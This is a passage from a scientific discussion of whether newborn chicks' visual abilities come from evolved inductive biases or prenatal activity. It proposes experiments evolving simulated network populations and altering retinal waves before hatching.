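A chick raised in a poor environment may have inherited inductive biases that evolved in a richer one. Its ancestors encountered many objects in changing light, and natural selection may have favoured brains that coped with that variety. Convolutional networks have a slightly similar history, because their designers took the basic layout from studies of animal vision.

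This argument can explain away any success in a poor environment, so it needs a test that could show it is wrong. Researchers could evolve the starting weights of two populations of simulated networks, one among many objects and the other with only one, keeping the number of generations and the strength of selection the same. Untrained networks from both populations would then train in the same one-object chamber. If inherited biases reflect the variety of the ancestors' environment, the networks whose ancestors had many objects should recognise the object from new angles more accurately. Testing the networks before training as well would show whether they had inherited useful features or just a better ability to learn.

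A more specific version would vary only the lighting for one population and only the angle for the other. Each population should then generalise better across the factor that varied for its ancestors. If both generalised equally well across both factors, the evolved bias would be more general than a record of past variety.

Activity before birth is a rival explanation. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) suggests that a general learner can acquire some of a newborn's visual organisation from simulated prenatal experience. If so, evolution might have needed to supply only a simple source of moving patterns and a way to learn from them, rather than any knowledge of objects. Experimenters could test this in chicks by disrupting or altering the retinal waves before hatching, then repeating the single-object and hidden-object tests.
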